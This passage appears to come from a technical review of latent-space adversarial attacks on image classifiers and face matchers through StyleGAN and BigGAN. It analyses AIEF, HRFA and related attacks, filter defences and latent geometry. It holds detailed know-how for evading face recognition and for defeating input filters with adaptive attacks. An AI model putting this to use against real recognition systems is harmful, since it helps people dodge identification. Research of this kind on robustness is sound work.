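∂L_image / ∂σᵢ = (gᵢΔzᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼgⱼΔzⱼ) / Σσ

The term gᵢΔzᵢ is the rate at which the image loss increases as feature i gets more weight. The sum after the minus sign is the average of these rates over all features, weighted by their shares. Gradient descent raises σᵢ when feature i's rate is below average and lowers σᵢ when the rate is above average. The victim model affects the formula only through Δz.

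A feature that affects neither the image nor the victim model's output has zero cost. Once the image has changed, the average cost is normally positive, so this feature's cost is below average and its weight increases. AIEF can therefore rank a feature as "effective" because changing it does nothing.

Sun and colleagues found that large changes to StyleGAN's latent code in some directions hardly alter the face. An image loss would reward movement in those directions.

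Chen and colleagues trained the shifts Δz on the victim loss, but the size of a shift still reveals little about how strongly a feature affects FaceNet, which the weights don't capture either. Adam divides each number's step by the recent size of that number's own gradient, so a feature with a weak but steady effect on FaceNet moves about as far as one with a strong effect. Δz therefore mainly records which way to push each feature, and multiplying weight by shift adds little information about the feature's influence to what the weight already measures.

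### The missing control

Chen and colleagues could have tested the ranking by repeating the 50% run with a random half of the features, but they report no such run. Without it, the top half's average distance of 1.295 has no baseline for comparison.

As a crude estimate for a random half of the features, suppose that all the features' effects add up in the same direction and that each feature moves as far as it does in the full attack. The random half would then move FaceNet's output half as far, so the squared distance would be a quarter of the full attack's 1.620, or about 0.41. The top half achieved three times that. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the ranking for two reasons. Features with large weights move further by construction, so the top half already accounts for most of the movement in the full attack. An attack restricted to a random half could also move those features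 further to compensate for the missing ones. An actual run might have given anything from 0.41 to 1.620.

Later work on explaining classifiers made comparisons much closer to the missing one. It used StyleSpace, the set of all styles that StyleGAN2's layers receive after their linear maps convert w. At 1024×1024 resolution, StyleSpace has 9,088 numbers. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, ranked StyleSpace numbers by how strongly each lowers the classifier's score for the correct class, averaged over many generated images. The images were MNIST digits, half with added blur and noise.

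The values of the three top-ranked numbers were distributed visibly differently in correctly classified and misclassified images, while those of three random numbers were not. Random numbers are the right control, though three is a small sample. Le Coz and colleagues also measured how far each code lay from the centre of the correctly classified ones. The classifier's accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew when they computed it from about 100 top-ranked numbers, but not when they used most or all of the numbers. Selecting a few features therefore helps, provided the selection uses the victim classifier's own response.

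*Explaining in Style* (2021), from researchers at Google, measures this response directly instead of relying on gradients. Its procedure, AttFind, works like this:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to class y.
2. For every image and every StyleSpace number, shift the number up, then down, and record how much the classifier's score for y changes.
3. Average the changes over all images. Discard a number if shifting it either way raises the score, because its effect has no consistent direction.
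4. Keep the number and direction with the largest average effect.
5. Remove the images on which that one shift already had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

That paper compares two ways of choosing StyleSpace numbers, using an ordinary StyleGAN2 and a limit of ten numbers per image for both. The left column below shows results for an earlier method, which picks the numbers whose values differ most between the two labels. The right column shows results for AttFind. Each figure is the share of 1,000 images for which the classifier's prediction changed.

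| Classifier | Chosen by difference between labels | Chosen by measured effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% |
| Eye disease in retinal scans | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On faces, AttFind changed most of the classifier's answers by altering ten well-chosen numbers out of thousands, while AIEF needed about half of its features. The two tasks differ, and AttFind changes each number more than AIEF does, so the gap doesn't directly measure how poor AIEF's ranking is. But it does show that the choice of features can matter greatly, and that choosing them without using the classifier can miss most of the benefit.

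The retinal scans, by contrast, failed because the StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier generated only healthy eyes, so no choice of latent values could have worked.

AttFind would still make a poor attack because it doesn't limit how the image changes. When people described its top-ranked latent coordinate for the age classifier, all of them used the word "glasses". Adding glasses may be acceptable in an adversarial example for age, but an adversarial example for gender must not change the features that make someone look male or female. AttFind measures only the effect on the victim classifier, while AIEF measures only the change to the image.

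### Do filters remove the attack?

Chen and colleagues also passed the finished images through three defences meant to clean an image before FaceNet compares it. The first is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The second resizes the image at random and pads it with black. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed this defence and found that shifting or resizing an image by a single pixel could disrupt an attack. The third is pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with random neighbours and then smooths out the resulting noise, as described in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018).

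| Defence | FaceNet distance, AIEF | FaceNet distance, PGD | Pixel deviation, AIEF | Pixel deviation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.620 | 1.633 | 12.96 | 1.32 |
| JPEG compression | 1.617 | 0.992 | 13.20 | 2.71 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1.487 | 0.329 | 41.32 | 40.22 |
| Pixel deflection | 1.566 | 0.351 | 14.73 | 10.16 |

AIEF's average distance stays above the threshold in every row, while PGD's falls below it as soon as any filter is applied. Chen and colleagues say this is because the filters remove noise, and AIEF's changes are not noise.

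That is plausible, but AIEF's changes are also about ten times larger than PGD's. The deviation formula adds up the three colour channels, so dividing by √3 gives the typical change per pixel value. If values run up to 255, as PGD's step length of 1 suggests, AIEF changes each value by about 7.5 levels and PGD by less than one. Experiments often let PGD change values by up to 8 levels, but here it fooled FaceNet with a change so small that rounding to whole levels would almost remove it.

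The table allows a rough estimate of how much the filters themselves change the images. If a filter's change is unrelated to the attack's, the squares of the two changes add. JPEG then contributes √(2.71² − 1.32²), or about 2.4, to the PGD images and 2.5 to the AIEF images. So compression changed the PGD images nearly twice as much as the attack had, but the AIEF images only a fifth as much. For pixel deflection, the filter's change is over seven times the size of the attack for PGD and about half the size for AIEF. A PGD attack with AIEF's deviation of 12.96 might have survived as well, so the table doesn't show whether AIEF survived because of the kind of change it makes or the size of that change.

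There is still good reason to expect filters to struggle against attacks that change an image's content. A face matcher has to work on compressed photographs, and FaceNet does. Schroff and colleagues found that, at a fixed rate of false matches, it accepted 86.5% of genuine pairs at JPEG quality 90 and 81.4% at quality 20. A filter that leaves faces recognisable has to preserve the shape of the jaw and the set of the eyes, so it will also preserve an attack that works by changing them.

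Six years later, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) provided much stronger evidence in *StyleAT*. They attacked face matchers through StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, and then tried six filters: blurring, two kinds of smoothing, JPEG, coarser colour values and added random noise. The filters raised the matchers' accuracy by at most 6.0 percentage points, compared with up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack that also makes visible edits to faces. Shapira and colleagues think DiffPrivate hides pixel noise among its edits, and their frequency analysis fits this. More than 90% of the StyleGAN3 attack's energy lay in broad, low-frequency changes, within about half the frequency range that DiffPrivate needed. Both attacks make substantial edits, so edit size explains less of the difference in how well the filters worked than it does between AIEF and PGD.

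None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the filter, and noise-based attacks are more effective in that setting than the AIEF table suggests. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an ImageNet classifier protected by pixel deflection. Replacing pixels blocks the gradient, so they used a substitute gradient for that step and ran PGD as usual. With a limit of 4 levels out of 255, accuracy fell to 0%. When they chose the wrong answer in advance, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, counting a success only if the randomised defence gave that answer in nine runs out of ten.

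Random resizing has a similar weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that an attacker can sample many random transformations at each step and average the victim's gradients over them to find one image that fools the victim under most of them. Athalye and Carlini write that security against only unaware attackers "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Both publications predate AIEF. Noise attacks can therefore also beat a filter that the attacker knows about, and a feature-based attack has the smaller advantage of working without being adapted to the filter.

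### BigGAN and the four classes

For object classification, Chen and colleagues used a BigGAN with 512×512 output and a 128-number code. They treated the code as having no hierarchy like that of StyleGAN's layers, so the weights rank individual numbers but don't show whether coarse or fine structure matters more. They attacked three standard ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152, DenseNet121 and VGG19. The victim loss was the classifier's confidence in the correct class.

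This loss has a very small gradient when the classifier is confident. The attack probably worked anyway because Adam rescales small gradients to steps of ordinary size. This rescaling helps the search get started, though it also blurs the ranking of features.

The attack succeeded on more than 95% of images for all three classifiers, with pixel deviations of the same order as on faces. In the published examples, the background or the object's outline changes, but the object stays the same. ResNet152 classified a goldfinch as a quill pen, an eagle as a stingray, a Blenheim spaniel as a chain saw and a steel arch bridge as a lacewing fly. These labels are useful evidence that the classifier was wrong, because no reasonable change to a spaniel makes it a chain saw. When a latent attack changes the label from church to tower, the new label may be correct because the image itself may have changed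 that much.

The experiment used only those four classes. Chen and colleagues explain this by wrongly stating that the official public BigGAN can generate only four. The official demonstration notebook from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, loads BigGAN models for 128, 256 and 512 pixels, in both the original and deep versions. The class input has an entry for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the notebook's examples include a cheeseburger, a golden retriever and a hen.

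The generator did not limit the experiment, since anyone with the public BigGAN model could have run the attack on all 1,000 classes. The mistake matters because it makes a gap in the evidence look unavoidable. A success rate above 95% on four classes is weak evidence about the other 996, because classes differ greatly in how well BigGAN generates them and how easily a classifier confuses them with similar classes.

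### HRFA drops the weights

HRFA changes the latent code directly and minimises the image loss plus λ times the victim loss. Like AIEF, it uses BigGAN for objects and StyleGAN for faces at up to 1024×1024, but it drops σ, the alternating updates and the ranking.

One might expect this to bring back the distortion that AIEF was supposed to prevent. It needn't, because the sum already weighs each feature's effect against its cost. Take the simplest case, with features that don't interact. Let feature i cost mᵢδᵢ² in image loss when it moves by δᵢ, and let it lower the victim loss by vᵢδᵢ. The sum to minimise is

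Σ (mᵢδᵢ² − λvᵢδᵢ)

and each feature's best move is

δᵢ = λvᵢ / (2mᵢ)

A feature moves far if it affects the victim strongly and the image little. If it has no effect on the victim, vᵢ is zero and the feature stays where it is, even if moving it would barely change the image. AIEF's weights were meant to achieve this but cannot, because they depend only on the image loss. The sum also accounts for interactions between real features, because the image loss depends on their combined effect.

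The allocation is this good only if the search runs to its minimum. An attack that stops at the first wrong prediction may leave some features further from their starting values than necessary.

HRFA's evasion rates on BigGAN images ranged from 91.67% to 100%. On faces, its adversarial images were much closer to the originals, as measured by SSIM, than those from a noise-based baseline, with an average of 0.757 compared with 0.465. SSIM measures how well local patterns of brightness and contrast agree between two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical.

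The SSIM of 0.465 reflects how the baseline was set up more than how noise attacks perform in general. HRFA's baselines ran under loose limits that allowed a lot of noise. In the AIEF experiments, PGD pushed FaceNet to a distance of 1.633 while changing pixel values by less than one level on average, and a change that small should leave SSIM close to 1. The first version of the preprint therefore favours AIEF on surviving filters, because it compares it with a PGD attack too faint to survive them. The second favours HRFA on image quality, because it compares it with noise strong enough to spoil the picture. A fair test would run PGD at a range of limits and plot, for each, how similar the image stays and how often it gets past the filters. HRFA might well do better in such a test, at least against filters that the attacker doesn't know about, but the published numbers don't establish this.

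The filtering results on faces also depend on the threshold for a match. After pixel deflection, HRFA's faces had an average FaceNet distance of 1.14. The average face would still avoid a match at a threshold of 1.1, but Schroff and colleagues mention that value only as one that would correctly separate a handful of example pairs with difficult light and pose. At 1.242, the threshold they selected on LFW and Chen and colleagues used for AIEF, FaceNet would match the face to the original again. AIEF's average after the same filter was 1.566, so HRFA, the simpler attack, seems to have kept closer to the original face and given up some of its margin against the filter.

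HRFA's BigGAN experiments cover only two ImageNet classes, down from four, so the high evasion rates rest on even less variety. The attacks were again not adapted to the filters. If anything, this makes the test harder for HRFA, because an attacker with gradients could optimise through the filter. It makes a much bigger difference for the noise baseline, since pixel deflection fails once PGD is adapted to it.

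BoundStyle, a 2026 attack from Shapira and colleagues, also uses no feature weights, and it has no image loss. It minimises the matcher's similarity score for the two faces while keeping the total change to the latent code within a fixed length β. Its update divides the whole gradient by its largest entry. This preserves the proportions between features, so features with more influence on the matcher move further, which Adam would have prevented. The main directions the attack found correspond to ageing, pose and lighting.

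BoundStyle also reports more modest results for latent attacks that keep the person recognisable. With β at 2, a ResNet matcher still accepted 70.8% of genuine pairs on LFW and 59.6% on VGG-Face, another set of celebrity photographs. With β at 3, acceptance fell to 39.5% and 34.6%, but people also became substantially worse at telling that the photographs showed the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat the larger setting as a stress test. AIEF and HRFA report much stronger results against FaceNet, an older matcher, but they measure changes to the image with pixel differences and SSIM, which can't show when a face has become someone else's.

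## How the number of latent dimensions limits the attack

AIEF had to learn during each attack which numbers in the latent code were worth changing. An attacker can instead measure in advance how much the image changes when the code moves in each direction. Wang and Ponce measured this in seven GANs, including StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 and BigGAN-deep. Although they did not attack a classifier, their results, with some algebra, show how small a latent attack's change to the image can be, and why an ordinary gradient search tends to produce a much larger change.

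### Measuring how fast the image changes

If the latent code moves by a small step δ, the image changes by about Jδ, where J is the generator's Jacobian. The squared length of that change, in straight-line pixel distance, is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀHδ, with H = JᵀJ

Geometers call H a metric because it converts a step in the latent code into a distance between images. H has one row and one column for each number in the code, so for StyleGAN's w it is a 512×512 matrix regardless of image resolution.

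Each eigenvector of H is a direction in the latent space, and its eigenvalue h is the squared distance the image moves when the code takes a step of length 1 in that direction. If h is 100, a step of 0.1 moves the image by a distance of 1, whereas if h is 1, the same change takes a step ten times as long. The image changes produced by different eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, so their squared sizes add up.

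Wang and Ponce mainly used a version of H based on LPIPS instead of pixel distance. The formula stays the same, but J now describes how the code affects the recognition-network features that LPIPS compares. The choice made little difference to the eigenvalues, which correlated at 0.987 to 0.995 between the two versions in BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and an older face generator.

### A few directions cause most of the change

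In every GAN, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. The table shows how many directions account for a given share of the sum of all eigenvalues. That sum is the total squared image change from equal steps in every direction. The StyleGAN and BigGAN models here generate 256×256 images, and the StyleGAN2 model generates 512×512 images. FC6GAN is an older generator with an unusually long latent code.

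| Latent space | Numbers in the code | Directions for 99% of the change | For 99.9% | For 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, z and class embedding | 256 | 10 | 53 | 149 |
| BigGAN-deep, z only | 128 | 29 | 88 | 120 |
| StyleGAN faces, z | 512 | 12 | 27 | 52 |
| StyleGAN faces, w | 512 | 124 | 355 | 480 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, z | 512 | 7 | 17 | 41 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, w | 512 | 153 | 345 | 471 |
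| FC6GAN | 4,096 | 297 | 502 | 661 |

The length of a code is therefore a poor guide to how many directions in it noticeably change the image. FC6GAN's code is eight times as long as StyleGAN's w but has only 2.4 times as many directions in the 99% column. StyleGAN's z and w are equally long, but w spreads the change over ten times as many directions as z. Wang and Ponce did not measure W+.

The directions with the largest eigenvalues change the features people would name first. In BigGAN's z, they turn an animal's head or change its size and distance from the camera, and in the face generators they also change apparent age and sex. The directions with small eigenvalues affect backgrounds, shading and fine detail.

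Wang and Ponce tested the ranking on 185 people, who looked at images that had moved along one direction at a time. For the ten directions with the largest eigenvalues, 93.5% reported a change, compared with 48.5% for the ten with the smallest, even though the steps along the top directions were 5 to 10 times shorter.

The metric H describes the area around a single code, so it would be of little use to an attacker if it changed completely from one image to the next. To test whether it does, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors at one code, measured how fast the image changed along them at a second code, and compared those speeds with the eigenvalues at the second code. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.89 in the w of the face generators, and 0.62 to 0.73 in the z of the face generators. An attacker can therefore average H over many codes once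 and reuse the average, at least for BigGAN and w. Without the logarithm, the correlation in BigGAN falls to 0.658, so the average gives the order of magnitude of each direction's effect more reliably than its exact size.

### Why random directions hide the unevenness

Someone who tried a few random directions in these spaces would probably find that they change the image by similar amounts. A random direction contains a little of every eigenvector, so the squared image change per unit step is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. For a code of k numbers, Wang and Ponce show that the variance of this average across random directions is only 2/(k + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. With BigGAN's 256 numbers, its standard deviation is about 11 times smaller than that of the eigenvalues. BigGAN's eigenvalues span more than six orders of magnitude, while the rate of image change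 along random directions has a standard deviation of less than one order of magnitude.

This also explains why path length regularisation, the StyleGAN2 training penalty meant to even out the effect of steps in w, achieves so little. It penalises differences between the effects of steps in random directions, and these differences are small even when the eigenvalues differ greatly. At 256×256, 157 directions in StyleGAN2's w account for 99% of the change, not far above the 124 in the original StyleGAN, which was trained without the penalty.

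Almost everything an attacker learns from a random probe of StyleGAN's z concerns the same 12 directions, the ones that change the image fastest. On average, only 12/512 (2.3%) of a random step's squared length lies along these directions, but they produce 99% of the squared image change.

### The cheapest step

Suppose the attacker knows H and wants to fool the victim while changing the image as little as possible. Let m be the victim's margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of the best wrong class. Let u be the gradient of the difference "wrong score minus correct score" with respect to the pixels, and let g = Jᵀu be the same gradient with respect to the code. (In this derivation g is a gradient, not the generator.) If the victim and the generator both behave linearly over the step, the attacker's problem is to

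minimise δᵀHδ subject to gᵀδ = m

At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Hδ, must point along g, since otherwise the attacker could lower the cost without losing any of the effect on the victim. So δ is a multiple of H⁻¹g, and the constraint fixes the multiple:

δ = m · H⁻¹g / (gᵀH⁻¹g)

The squared image change is then m² / (gᵀH⁻¹g). HRFA's objective follows the same rule in the special case where features don't interact.

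An example with a two-number code shows how much this matters. Let H be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the first number changes the image ten times as fast as the second. Let g = (3, 1), so the first number has three times the second's effect on the victim, and let m = 1. A plain gradient step moves along g. Adam's first step rescales the gradient so that both numbers shift equally. Each of the three steps in the table is just long enough to reach the victim's decision boundary.

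| Step | Change to the code | Squared image change | Length of the code step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.300, 0.100) | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| Adam's first step | (0.250, 0.250) | 6.31 | 0.35 |
| Cheapest step | (0.028, 0.917) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The plain gradient step mostly changes the first number, because that number affects the victim more, but the step doesn't account for the first number also affecting the image ten times as much as the second. The step that changes the image least for the same effect on the victim changes almost only the second number. It moves the image less than a third as far (√0.92 against √9.01), but it moves the code almost three times as far.

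An attacker should not always apply the formula literally, because it can require very long code steps. If one eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another, the code must move a thousand times as far along its eigenvector to produce an image change of the same size. A step that long would take the code outside the region used to train the generator, and the linear approximation would also fail. A practical version adds a small constant to every eigenvalue before inverting H, which penalises long steps. With a constant of 1 in the example, the squared image change rises only from 0.92 to 0.97.

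Buzhinsky and colleagues found that image quality suffers when latent codes drift outward. Their gradient attacks on face classifiers minimised the length of the code step. Roughly half of the near-minimal attacks produced visible artefacts, and the attacked codes were typically longer than the originals. Image quality improved when they first shrank each code by 29% toward the centre, which left room for the attack to lengthen it again.

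### From latent dimensions to pixel distance

The same algebra gives the smallest pixel change available through the generator. At any image, the patterns that small code steps can produce form a flat space of at most k dimensions, called the tangent space of the image manifold. Let aᵢ be the pattern from eigenvector i, scaled to length 1. A unit step along that eigenvector changes the image by √hᵢ · aᵢ, so its effect on the victim is

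gᵢ = √hᵢ · (aᵢ · u)

Dividing gᵢ² by hᵢ leaves (aᵢ · u)², and adding these terms up over all directions gives the squared length of Pu, the part of the pixel gradient u that lies within the tangent space. Therefore

smallest image change = m / ‖Pu‖

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove an equivalent formula for a linear classifier and an attacker confined to any fixed subspace. An attacker who can change every pixel can move along u and needs a perturbation of size only m / ‖u‖. An attacker working through the generator needs a perturbation ‖u‖ / ‖Pu‖ times as large.

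The eigenvalues cancel out. A direction that barely changes the image contributes as much to the smallest attack as one that turns the head, provided its pattern overlaps equally with u and the code can move far enough. So in principle z and w allow equally small attacks, since both codes can produce the same patterns wherever the mapping network is locally invertible. In practice w works better because the useful steps differ less in length.

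The overlap between u and the tangent space depends on the victim, the generator and the image. The simplest assumption is that the tangent space points in a random direction. With n pixel values and k latent dimensions, a random k-dimensional space contains on average k/n of the squared length of u, so

latent attack / pixel attack ≈ √(n/k)

For StyleGAN's w, with n = 3,145,728 image values and k = 512 code numbers, the latent attack would have to change the image 78 times as much as a pixel attack. For W+, with k = 9,216, the factor is 18. BigGAN-deep's z has the same ratio of n to k as w, so its factor is also 78. If k equalled n and every direction were available, the factor would be 1, but the attack would be an ordinary noise attack. A longer code allows smaller changes partly because it allows changes that look less like meaningful content.

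### How far to trust the estimate

The square root comes from a theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016). For a linear classifier and a random subspace, the theorem bounds how far the true factor can be from √(n/k). For a two-class victim, the factor is between 70 and 89 for w, and between 18 and 19 for W+, with probability above 99%. So if these assumptions hold, the random choice of subspace adds little uncertainty.

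The argument is weakest in its assumptions, one of which is that the victim's decision boundary is nearly flat. The theorem for nonlinear classifiers requires that a large ball can touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. At 1024×1024, the ball's radius must be about 40,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary with w, and about 1,800 times with W+. This condition is sufficient for the proof, so a classifier that fails it may still follow the rule. Fawzi and colleagues report that deep networks matched their estimates closely.

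Godfrey and colleagues tested how the success rate depends on k by running PGD within random k-dimensional subspaces against classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet. When they limited the straight-line distance to ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε · √(k/n). At a fixed ε, it dropped sharply only when k fell below about 10% of n. W+ has 0.3% as many dimensions as its images and w has 0.016%, so both are far into the range where the restriction lowers the success rate.

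The square root applies only to straight-line distance. When Godfrey and colleagues instead limited the largest change to any pixel value, the usual limit for PGD, and let the attack alter only a random subset of the values, success depended on ε · k/n, without the root. That result doesn't carry over to a generator, which changes many pixels at once, but it shows that how much larger the change must be depends on how we measure it.

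The attack also assumes that the generator behaves linearly, and this assumption fails sooner. In Buzhinsky and colleagues' smallest pixel attacks on an ordinary face classifier, the typical change was 0.2% of the pixel range. Multiplying this by 78 gives 16%, which is far too large a change for the Jacobian at the starting image to predict reliably. Multiplying it by 18 gives a more plausible 4%. For a real photograph, inversion adds further error.

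Finally, a generator's tangent space isn't random. A face generator produces changes to faces, which a face matcher has learned to respond to. Godfrey and colleagues point out that well-chosen subspaces can do better than random ones, and the victim's training also seems to affect the overlap. Buzhinsky and colleagues compared an ordinary face classifier with one trained on noisy images. The noise-trained classifier withstood pixel changes 3.5 times as large, but an attack through the generator needed a code step of almost the same length for both. In the linear approximation, this requires the noise-trained classifier's gradient to be about 3.5 times better aligned with the patterns the generator produces, with stronger patterns weighted more heavily. The same code step would then change the image more, and they did observe larger image changes for the noise-trained classifiers.

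### Comparison with AIEF

AIEF's measured pixel deviation through W+ is about 10 times PGD's, compared with an estimate of 18 times for a random space. Taken at face value, this means the tangent space at StyleGAN's faces contains about 1% of the squared length of FaceNet's gradient, 3.5 times what a random space of the same size would contain. One would expect a larger share than random if a face generator suits an attack on a face matcher.

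However, neither attack minimised the image change. Chen and colleagues ran PGD for a fixed 100 steps of length 1, which may have changed the pixels more than necessary and so made the measured factor too small. AIEF did not minimise the image change for a given effect on FaceNet, which would make the factor too large. The published averages do not show which error is larger.

It is also unclear which n belongs in the formula. Face matchers and classifiers usually shrink an image before they process it. If FaceNet received the face at 224×224, its input would have 150,528 values. Most of what StyleGAN can draw survives shrinking, so a random subspace of that smaller space might be the fairer comparison, which would lower the estimate for W+ from 18 to 4. AIEF's factor of 10 lies between the two, so it is compatible with the square-root rule but can't confirm it. The calculation also suggests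 that drawing the same face at a higher resolution does not by itself make a latent attack harder if the victim model discards the extra pixels.

A proper test would attack the same victim through w and through W+, minimising the image change each time. The rule predicts that W+ would need about a quarter as much change as w, because it has 18 times as many dimensions. W+ can't do worse than w, because every image available from w is also available from W+.

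### Finding the small change

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) defines the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of test images that some step of a given length within the subspace can push across the boundary. This rate assumes the best possible attacker, who always finds such a step if one exists. A real attacker has to search for it, and the unevenness of H makes that search harder, even though it cancelled out of the formula for the smallest change.

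Consider again a plain gradient step in the code. If the tangent space has no special orientation, the step costs about √(n/k′) times as much as a pixel attack, where

k′ = (Σhᵢ)² / Σhᵢ²

k′ equals k when all eigenvalues are the same and approaches 1 when a single one dominates. When 12 directions hold 99% of the sum, as in StyleGAN's z, k′ can't be much more than 12. At 256×256, the plain step in z then costs at least 127 times as much as a pixel attack, and in w at least 39 times. The cheapest step costs only 20 times as much in either. (These figures use the LPIPS eigenvalues in place of pixel ones, which the close correlation between the two makes reasonable.) The plain gradient has access to all 512 dimensions but makes little use of most of them.

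Repeating the step helps if the objective includes an image-distance term, because that term pulls the code back most strongly along the directions that change the image fastest. The improvement is slow because the attacker has to choose a step size small enough to avoid overshooting in the fastest direction. Along a direction whose eigenvalue is 100,000 times smaller, the search then covers only 0.5% of the distance to the best value in 500 rounds, and many attacks stop sooner. This gives a more precise meaning to Chen and colleagues' complaint that high-resolution images distort when an attack changes all the features at once. By the time the search stops, it has changed pose, age and sex a lot but has barely moved along the subtle directions.

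Adam speeds up the slow directions, but it adjusts each number in the code separately, so it can miss a slow direction that mixes many numbers, as eigenvectors usually do. Wang and Ponce therefore rotated the code so that its axes matched the eigenvectors of the average H, and ran Adam on the rotated code. This gave modest gains in two inversion tests. The average LPIPS error fell from 0.189 to 0.162 for ImageNet photographs in BigGAN, and from 0.344 to 0.334 for celebrity faces in the 1024×1024 StyleGAN. But when they inverted an older face generator's own images, the rotation raised the error from 0.027 to 0.045.

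A simpler remedy is to search fewer directions. Wang and Ponce used a gradient-free search to find images that strongly activate a chosen unit in a recognition network. They cut FC6GAN's 4,096 dimensions to the 500 with the largest eigenvalues and took smaller steps along those that change the image faster. The reduced search reached activations just as high. An attack might lose more from this cut, because it has to keep the picture recognisable as well as change the victim model's output, and the discarded directions are the ones that alter the picture least.

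More latent dimensions thus make smaller changes possible while making them harder to find, and work from 2026 shows both effects. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a code much shorter than the image leaves an attack too few directions. Their method keeps the original photograph x₀ and adds only the difference between two decoded images:

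x′ = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

G is the decoder of an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, and z₀ is the code of the photograph. When z equals z₀, the two decoded images cancel and x′ is exactly the original, so the attack no longer starts with an inversion error.

Khine and colleagues also say that this expands the search from k dimensions to as many as 2k, but their theorem gives 2k only as an upper limit for the set of differences between any two decoded images. In an attack on a given photograph, z₀ stays fixed and only z varies, so the available images are the image manifold shifted by a constant, which still has at most k dimensions. Even doubling the number of dimensions would lower the random estimate by only 29%. The benefit more likely comes from removing the inversion error.

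The attack still achieves strong results. It has hard-label access, and its search follows CGBA, a method that works directly on pixels. After 1,000 queries against a vision transformer (a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the latent attack's images had an average SSIM of 0.956 with the originals, compared with 0.827 for CGBA. The pixel attack can in principle make smaller changes than any latent attack, but it had not found them within 1,000 queries. One reason, as *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) explains, is that a fixed number of random probes covers a space more thinly the more dimensions it has. After 10,000 queries, the gap had almost closed on the vision transformer (0.996 against 0.993) but remained wide on ResNet50, a convolutional classifier (0.997 against 0.892).

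## Attacking StyleGAN's style and noise inputs, and training against such attacks

An attacker can also directly change the styles and noise inputs that StyleGAN's layers receive, without changing the code w. Poursaeed and colleagues (2019, revised 2020) did this and then trained classifiers on the attack images. The classifiers became slightly more accurate on clean images, whereas training on PGD examples usually lowers that accuracy.

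### The signed updates

The attack starts from a random StyleGAN image. Write s for the styles of all layers, η for the noise, g for the synthesis network, F for the victim classifier, and J for the classification loss measured against a target class t. Each round applies one or both of these updates:

s ← s − ε · sign(∇ₛ J(F(g(s, η)), t))

η ← η − δ · sign(∇_η J(F(g(s, η)), t))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every style number moves by ε and every noise number by δ. In a targeted attack, t is the wrong class the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, but Poursaeed and colleagues found it more effective to aim for the class with the lowest probability than to raise the loss on the correct class. The attack stops as soon as the victim's answer is wrong.

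They tested the attack on two collections of photographs. LSUN contains scenes such as bedrooms, and objects such as cars and cats. CelebA-HQ contains 30,000 celebrity faces at 1024×1024 pixels, which the victim sorted by gender. For LSUN, ε was 0.004 in untargeted attacks and 0.005 in targeted ones, with δ at 0.2 in both. For faces, ε was 0.004 and δ was 0.1. The table gives the average number of rounds needed to fool the victim over 1,000 images, with standard deviations.

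| Attack | Styles | Noise inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, untargeted | 6.8 ± 3.6 | 3.7 ± 1.8 |
| LSUN, targeted | 9.1 ± 4.2 | 4.5 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA-HQ | 7.3 ± 3.0 | 6.2 ± 4.1 |

The objective has no image-distance term and no pixel limit, so only the step size and the early stop keep the image near its starting point. After 6.8 rounds, no style number can have moved by more than about 0.027. Such small shifts are enough because there are so many of them. To first order, a signed step lowers the loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for number i, so adding more numbers increases the drop without making the largest single shift any bigger.

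The noise attack needs fewer rounds partly because a 1024×1024 StyleGAN has about 2.8 million noise values. But its steps are also 25 to 50 times as large as the style attack's, and Poursaeed and colleagues warn that this difference makes a fair comparison difficult.

Changing the styles instead of w also gives the attacker more freedom. At 4×4 resolution, each layer has 512 feature maps and therefore 1,024 style numbers, a scale and a bias for each map. These are normally computed by a linear map from the 512 numbers of w, so the styles it produces can vary in at most 512 dimensions, even in the unrestricted form of W+. The signed updates can also move the styles in the remaining dimensions. StyleGAN was not trained with such styles, which is a good reason to keep the steps small.

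The attacker can confine the updates to some of the 18 layers. Layers 1 to 6 work at 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, layers 7 to 12 at 32×32 to 128×128, and layers 13 to 18 at 256×256 to 1024×1024. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the early layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers determine the furniture, and the last layers set colours and materials. Style attacks changed poses and colours, and sometimes removed or inserted an object. Noise attacks made much subtler changes. When the attacker updates both at once, the style changes usually dominate.

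### What people saw

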